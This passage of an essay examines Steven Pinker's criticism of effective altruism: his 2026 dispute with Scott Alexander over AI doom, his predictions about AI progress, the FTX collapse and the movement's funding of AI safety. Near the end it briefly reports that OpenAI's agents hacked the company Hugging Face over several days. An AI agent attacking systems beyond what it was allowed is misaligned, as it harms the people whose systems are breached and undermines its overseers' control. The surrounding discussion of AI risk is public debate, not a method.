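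Pinker replied on 26 September, declining a formal debate. He wrote that such debates turn a complex question into a dichotomy and reward zingers, and that he had taken part in only one. He apologised for any inadvertent offence and said he had never called Alexander names. But he maintained that most of the "doomer scenarios" are preposterous, starting with the paperclip maximiser, and gave four arguments. One was his old point that intelligence is a mechanism rather than a quantity of power that extends from animals through humans to an omniscient machine.

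This shifted the dispute from conduct to the arguments themselves, which Alexander (2026) addressed in order on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had wanted one because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". He answered the argument about intelligence by saying that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human beings.

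Steady improvement alone doesn't guarantee this. The sum of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on keeps growing but never reaches one. Alexander accepted that progress will level off eventually, but he saw no compelling reason to think it will stop just below the human level. Pinker's account of intelligence doesn't supply one, since it implies that all systems have limits, including people.

Alexander also defended the idea that intelligence can be treated as one quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*. Hanania had suggested to Pinker in 2023 that arguments about *g* had primed people to imagine a single scale of intelligence for all species and machines. Alexander replied, in effect, that such a scale is a fair description. He cited research that found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds, and observed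 that the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast political events best, often without special training in those skills. This evidence counts somewhat against Pinker's view that intelligence consists of separate mechanisms, each good at its own problems, but it doesn't show that intelligence can replace experiments.

Pinker answered at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* on 23 November. Alexander had written that he would love to read Pinker's words aloud to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. Pinker used those two words as the heading of his first section and put the extinction scene from *AI 2027* beneath it. He also remarked that 2027, which the forecasters had called their most likely year, was about six weeks away. This is a little unfair, because the killing in their story happens in mid-2030, so 2027 must be the date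 of an earlier stage.

According to Robbins's satirical commentary, Pinker called concern for the suffering of machines "depraved", while Alexander compared people who dismiss it to surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthesia. Pinker was far more tentative about oysters and cockroaches in 2021. He can point to a difference, since his reasoning then relied on brain circuits that animals share with humans, which computers lack. But someone who doesn't know how simple a nervous system can be and still produce pain should be careful about ruling it out in other kinds of system.

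Four days later Pinker made his case on Michael Shermer's podcast. The episode page for Shermer (2026), *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, lists much the same questions, including whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power and what "superintelligence" means.

### His record on AI progress

Alexander's most damaging charge is that Pinker has repeatedly underrated AI. He wrote that Pinker seemed to find it implausible, at each new GPT model, that AI would get any more intelligent. Alexander dated the first such prediction to 2019, around the time of GPT-2.

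His second example comes from the 2022 debate with Aaronson, which also involved the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at simple arithmetic, such as counting the trophies on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes. By Alexander's account, Pinker guessed that they would keep making them, and GPT-4 then solved the trophy problem easily.

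The third is an interview about ChatGPT from February 2023. Pinker observed that the AI of the day couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Alexander reads this as a broader prediction than it is. AI could improve a great deal without improving exponentially, and whether its improvement has been exponential depends on what is measured. Still, the prediction was a poor guide to what came next. An internal OpenAI model a step beyond GPT-6 has now solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for how fluids move.

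Alexander is right that this record should make people doubt Pinker's claims about what AI can't do. It has less bearing on his claims about AI's goals, since he could have been wrong about every model since GPT-2 and still be right that a more capable one won't try to kill anybody. But his first premise rests partly on the limits of machine intelligence, so each time AI does something he didn't expect, his argument depends more on the claim that engineers will keep control of what their systems do.

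### The AI dangers he wants people to work on

Pinker accepts that AI poses dangers. The subtitle of his September letter begins "The dangers of AI are real", and the subtitle of his November essay presents it as an explanation of "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". Robbins reads Pinker and Alexander as agreeing that AI is dangerous and needs regulation but not a ban. She mentions a list of safeguards in Pinker's essay, which seems to include making companies liable for the harm they cause. She reports that Pinker also argued that AI's dependence on chips and electricity is a form of insurance against an apocalypse, whereas Alexander expects people to hand over power to AI themselves. Alexander wants limits on computing power. According to Robbins, he sees only two possible futures, in which either research on controlling AI succeeds or the world permanently bans minds smarter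 than ours.

In practice, work on AI safety and work on AI doom are harder to separate than Pinker's subtitle suggests. Finding out why a model fails to follow instructions, or how to shut one down reliably, makes ordinary accidents less likely, and extinction too, if extinction is possible. A donor who agreed with Pinker could fund that research just to prevent accidents. She would probably give it less than Alexander would, and would have little reason to fund bunkers or work that matters only if machines try to take over.

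## The FTX collapse and where he thinks the movement went wrong

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the best-known example of earning to give. According to Crary (2023), a philosopher and critic of effective altruism, MacAskill met Bankman-Fried in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was an MIT undergraduate, and advised him to earn to give. By the spring of 2022 he had an estimated fortune of $26 billion, according to Quartz, and FTX was one of the movement's biggest funders. MacAskill and other longtermists with ties to Oxford advised FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund.

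FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. Hoffower (2022) reported in *Fortune* a few days later that Bankman-Fried had used customers' money to cover losses. A New York jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

Pinker had doubts about the movement before FTX collapsed. On 6 September 2022 he shared Christine Emba's column against longtermism and wrote that effective altruism might lurch towards "hypothetical helping of the nonexistent, neither E nor A". *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) cites this post as "Pinker, 2022". On 5 December, about three weeks after the bankruptcy, Pinker (2022) recommended an essay that he thought explained why EA had become "something not so E and not so A". He gave two of its reasons, that effective altruists overestimate human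 knowledge and that they have contempt for human institutions.

### Bankman-Fried's motives

In his December 2023 interview with Quillette, Pinker said he suspected Bankman-Fried of "cynical rationalizations", meaning that Bankman-Fried had excused his pursuit of billions by saying he would give them all away. Pinker thought commentators should have seen through this instead of treating it as the essence of effective altruism. He also complained that the *New York Times* kept defining the movement as earning to give, and suspected that journalists wanted to discredit an idea that was popular with tech elites.

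He is right about the definition. A doctor who gives a tenth of an ordinary salary to malaria charities is following the movement's advice, even though she didn't choose her job for the money. But the journalists' mistake has a more innocent explanation. 80,000 Hours began in 2011 with earning to give as its central idea, according to Gleiberman, although it has since stopped promoting that idea. Sam Bankman-Fried, the most famous person to follow that advice, had also just lost his customers' money.

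It is harder to tell whether Bankman-Fried was cynical. Quartz reported that FTX's foundation claimed to have given away $140 million by October 2022, about 0.5% of his estimated fortune that spring. That fits Pinker's suspicion, though the fortune existed largely on paper and the foundation was young. But Bankman-Fried took up the plan as a student, before he had a fortune to justify. He could have sincerely meant to give the money away while being dishonest about how he got it.

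The case would be more awkward for effective altruism if Bankman-Fried was sincere, because a donor who judges everything by its expected value might persuade himself that gambling with other people's deposits was worth the risk. Soon after the bankruptcy, MacAskill wrote that if FTX's executives had deceived customers, they were "not acting in accordance with the principles of effective altruism", as The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism* reports. But the principle of doing the most good contains no rule against fraud, and it needs one, or at least a strong presumption that fraud does more harm than the person committing it expects. Pinker's 2021 condition on earning to give has the same gap.

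### The essay he recommended

Pinker praised the essay *On the Differences Between Ecomodernism and Effective Altruism*, which Alex Trembath wrote for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank where he was then deputy director. Ecomodernists are environmentalists who want to use technology and economic growth to reduce humanity's impact on nature. Trembath liked much about effective altruists, but he considered their longtermism unworkable and their distrust of institutions impractical.

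Trembath based his case against longtermism on an argument by the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that central planners could never gather all the scattered knowledge an economy depends on. Trembath observed that this knowledge at least exists today, whereas longtermists need to know about people and societies that don't exist yet, which makes their task harder than the planners' was. He added that FTX's collapse had exposed the limits of longtermists' expected value calculations even in the short term.

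This resembles Pinker's argument about forking paths, but Trembath takes it too far. He wrote that "we simply have no idea" how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth in the next century, but astronomers can estimate this from the craters left by past impacts and from tracking most of the large asteroids that come near. Trembath also ridiculed the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, for putting the chance of a catastrophe such as a supervolcano or a giant asteroid at one in six. Ord's figure, from his 2020 book *The Precipice*, covers every existential risk over the coming century, and AI makes up more than half of it. Ord put the risk from asteroids and comets at about one in a million.

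Trembath's complaint about institutions began with the movement's donors. Cryptocurrency appeals to people who dislike central banks and financial regulators, and he suspected that effective altruists had welcomed crypto money because they shared this dislike. He thought it also explained why they favoured cheap health programmes and uncertain existential risks over problems that require government action, such as public education, crime and climate change.

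Johannes Ackva, a former Breakthrough Institute employee who ran a climate fund for effective altruists, replied to Trembath on the institute's site in *Effective Altruism Isn't Unworkably Longtermist or Anti-Institutionalist*. He said that longtermist projects had received less than a third of the movement's funding as of August 2022, so Trembath's criticism didn't apply to most of its work. On the knowledge problem, he argued, much as Greaves and MacAskill had, that work to prevent extinction needs only near-term forecasts.

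Ackva also pointed out that Bankman-Fried had been the Democratic Party's second-largest donor, and that nobody would conclude from this that the Democrats despised institutions. He said the movement favored neglected causes because, other things being equal, a donor can add more where few others are giving. Reducing the risk of nuclear war, for example, got about a hundredth of the philanthropic attention that climate change did. His own fund paid for advocacy to improve climate policy, which suggests that the people running it had not given up on governments.

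Ackva has the better argument about governments, but Trembath was right to be uneasy about the donors. Crary reports that the Future Fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill's main organisation, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he advised. MacAskill also advised the Future Fund. An adviser with ties to both the giver and the receivers is poorly placed to ask hard questions about where the money comes from. A movement can make this mistake in running its own institutions without having contempt for other people's.

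Pinker called Trembath's essay excellent, but its arguments shouldn't all be attributed to him. His post doesn't mention crypto donors. Trembath also objected to how effective altruists weigh the lives of wild animals against human ones, and Pinker had been more tentative on that question in 2021. The verdict "not so E and not so A" is Pinker's own. Trembath thought the movement's founding ideas were worth preserving and that its spending on malaria and other neglected problems had been an improvement.

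### A habit of clever people

Pinker gave his own diagnosis in emails to Hanania in March 2023. Hanania writes in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* that the exchange began with an article about diminishing returns to intelligence. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* reproduces a passage in which Pinker blamed a "bad epistemic habit" that people who fear AI share with parts of effective altruism and of the rationalist community, an overlapping movement devoted to better reasoning. He said they chain dubious assumptions together, lose touch with experience, and ignore the countless nuisances that upset plans in the real world. He called this an occupational hazard of a community that "distinguishes itself by raw brainpower".

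He didn't explain why brainpower should have this effect, but one plausible reason is that clever people can construct long arguments and tend to admire others who do. A group of them may therefore reward ingenuity more than accuracy unless something regularly proves them wrong, as trials can for a malaria charity but not for a group trying to prevent extinction.

At least one of the movement's leaders saw a similar danger. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, a large funder that grew out of it. In a 2016 essay he defended funding projects that were more than 90 per cent likely to fail, if success would be valuable enough. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* quotes his admission that close relationships among people working on a cause brought a "greatly elevated risk that we aren't being objective". He thought the risk was worth taking. His admission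 makes Pinker's diagnosis more convincing because Karnofsky had also built an organisation around careful measurement.

The habit doesn't explain everyone's concern about AI, however. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), spent most of his time there on global health and related causes. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he recalls that he initially doubted whether AI work was as important as his colleagues thought. For several years he half expected progress in AI to slow down, but it continued. He changed his mind by comparing his expectations with events, which is what Pinker accuses the community of failing to do. But Berger learned from experience that AI improves quickly, which doesn't settle whether it could wipe out humanity.

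Pinker used the phrase "jumped the shark", American slang for something good turning ridiculous, in both these emails and the December 2023 interview. In the emails he applied it to the move from malaria to digital minds. In the interview he called AI doomerism "a bad turn" and objected to paying "theoreticians to fret" about people being turned into paperclips. He criticized only parts of the movement, and said that its founding principle "remains impeccable".

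### Whether the movement drifted

This account is based on the assumption that effective altruism started with malaria and moved on to AI. Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, spent four years following the movement's online discussions and analysed 4,836 texts by its organisations, leaders, members and funders. She names Pinker among the writers who treat longtermism as a departure from authentic effective altruism, and she argues that they have the history wrong.

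Gleiberman shows that several founders worked on existential risk from the beginning. Ord was writing with Bostrom by 2004 and was a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute when he came up with Giving What We Can in 2007. Bostrom helped design its first logo. In 2012, the year the movement took its name, MacAskill wrote approvingly that newcomers tended to start with poverty or animals and were then often persuaded by arguments about existential risk. Nick Beckstead, who helped found the Centre for Effective Altruism, talked to journalists about global poverty while writing a doctoral thesis on the far future.

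She concludes that the movement had two messages, one about poverty for the public and another about AI and the far future for committed members. In a companion paper, *Effective Altruism: Doing transhumanism better*, she calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits.

Gleiberman's evidence about the founders' interests is strong, but it doesn't prove that the work on poverty was a disguise. Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell separately in New York in 2007, and it has continued to direct large sums to health programmes. MacAskill made his remark about newcomers in public. Gleiberman says she has no doubt that everyone involved sincerely believes they are doing good. People can care about both malaria and extinction, and can start with malaria when talking to strangers because it is easier to explain.

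Still, her findings are a problem for Pinker's version of events. Many of the founders never believed effective altruism was only about measurable results, so they had no such view to abandon. They changed how openly they promoted their other interests. Pinker may well have formed his opinion from the public message, since the book he praised in 2015 was written for a general audience.

### How the money is divided

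The movement's spending shifted, even if its founders' interests stayed the same. The table compares GiveWell's funding, which mostly supports global health, with Coefficient Giving's grants for AI safety, AI security and building those fields. The figures come from GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* and Coefficient's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
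|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | $397 million | $427 million | about $1 billion |
| Coefficient Giving, AI | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion |

GiveWell's figure was more than twice Coefficient's in 2024, but the two should be about equal in 2026. Funding for AI work has therefore been catching up quickly, though funding for global health has also kept growing. The narrower comparison with malaria supports Pinker's case better. Malaria received 39 per cent of the money GiveWell directed in 2025, about $167 million, which is less than half of what Coefficient committed to AI.

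Neither row covers the whole movement. Coefficient pays for other health work, so the table understates spending on global health. But GiveWell had more than 35,000 donors in 2025, and many of them may not consider themselves effective altruists.

Coefficient's budget is probably a better guide to what committed effective altruists consider important. It directed just over $1 billion in 2025, roughly a third of it to AI. For 2026 it set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations, which GiveWell describes as a little over 10 per cent of Coefficient's expected giving. That implies a total of perhaps $1.6 billion. If more than $1 billion goes to AI, AI's share will be around three-fifths, or somewhat less if the total has risen since then. As recently as March 2026, Coefficient had warned that its AI spending might not increase dramatically that year.

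Outsiders can easily misread these trends. In *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, Jacco first concluded that the movement's grants had declined steadily since 2022 and that AI was displacing global health. He withdrew some of his conclusions after readers supplied missing figures. The fuller data suggested that total funding wasn't falling and that GiveWell's funding had held up, though it wasn't growing as fast as the rest.

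The movement's results also bear on the charge that it is no longer effective. In 2023 Alexander credited it with saving about 200,000 lives, treating 25 million cases of chronic parasite infection and getting 400 million chickens out of cages (*In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, Astral Codex Ten). GiveWell (2019), on a page updated in October 2026, estimates that the money it directed from 2009 to 2025 will prevent over 430,000 deaths. The two estimates of deaths prevented use different methods, so the difference between them doesn't measure three years of progress. But a movement with results on that scale is still effective by the standard Pinker recommends.

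Alexander also denied that the AI work betrays the health work. In his view, both come from asking logically which problems matter most, and the few people willing to care about neglected tropical diseases are often the same people who worry about superintelligence. Pinker could accept this and still object that the reasoning is only as good as the evidence available to correct it, and there is little such evidence about extinction.

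### Too close to the AI companies

Pinker thinks parts of the movement are too frightened of AI. By 2026 critics were making almost the opposite complaint, that effective altruists are too close to AI companies to restrain them. Alexander's 2023 tally of the movement's achievements contains a good deal of evidence for the critics' complaint. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Alexander described this technique as widely considered the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT, so safety researchers helped create the product that set off the AI boom.

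He also listed the movement's part in founding Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Its original investors included Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who, with his wife Cari Tuna, is Coefficient's largest funder. Coefficient expects the AI boom to bring a surge of new philanthropy. People who hope AI fortunes will fund their work have a reason to go easy on AI companies, much as the Future Fund's beneficiaries had a reason not to look too closely at FTX.

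Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days. Coefficient Giving also encourages people to leave the leading AI companies and start their own safety projects. This doesn't rule out a conflict of interest, but a funder that only wanted to protect those companies would be unlikely to pay for such work.

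Pinker wants altruists to spend less on preventing extinction, while the other critics want them to be more independent and to put more pressure on the companies. But he has reason to share some of the other critics' worry, because the ordinary safeguards he favours also depend on outsiders who can find out what AI systems have done.
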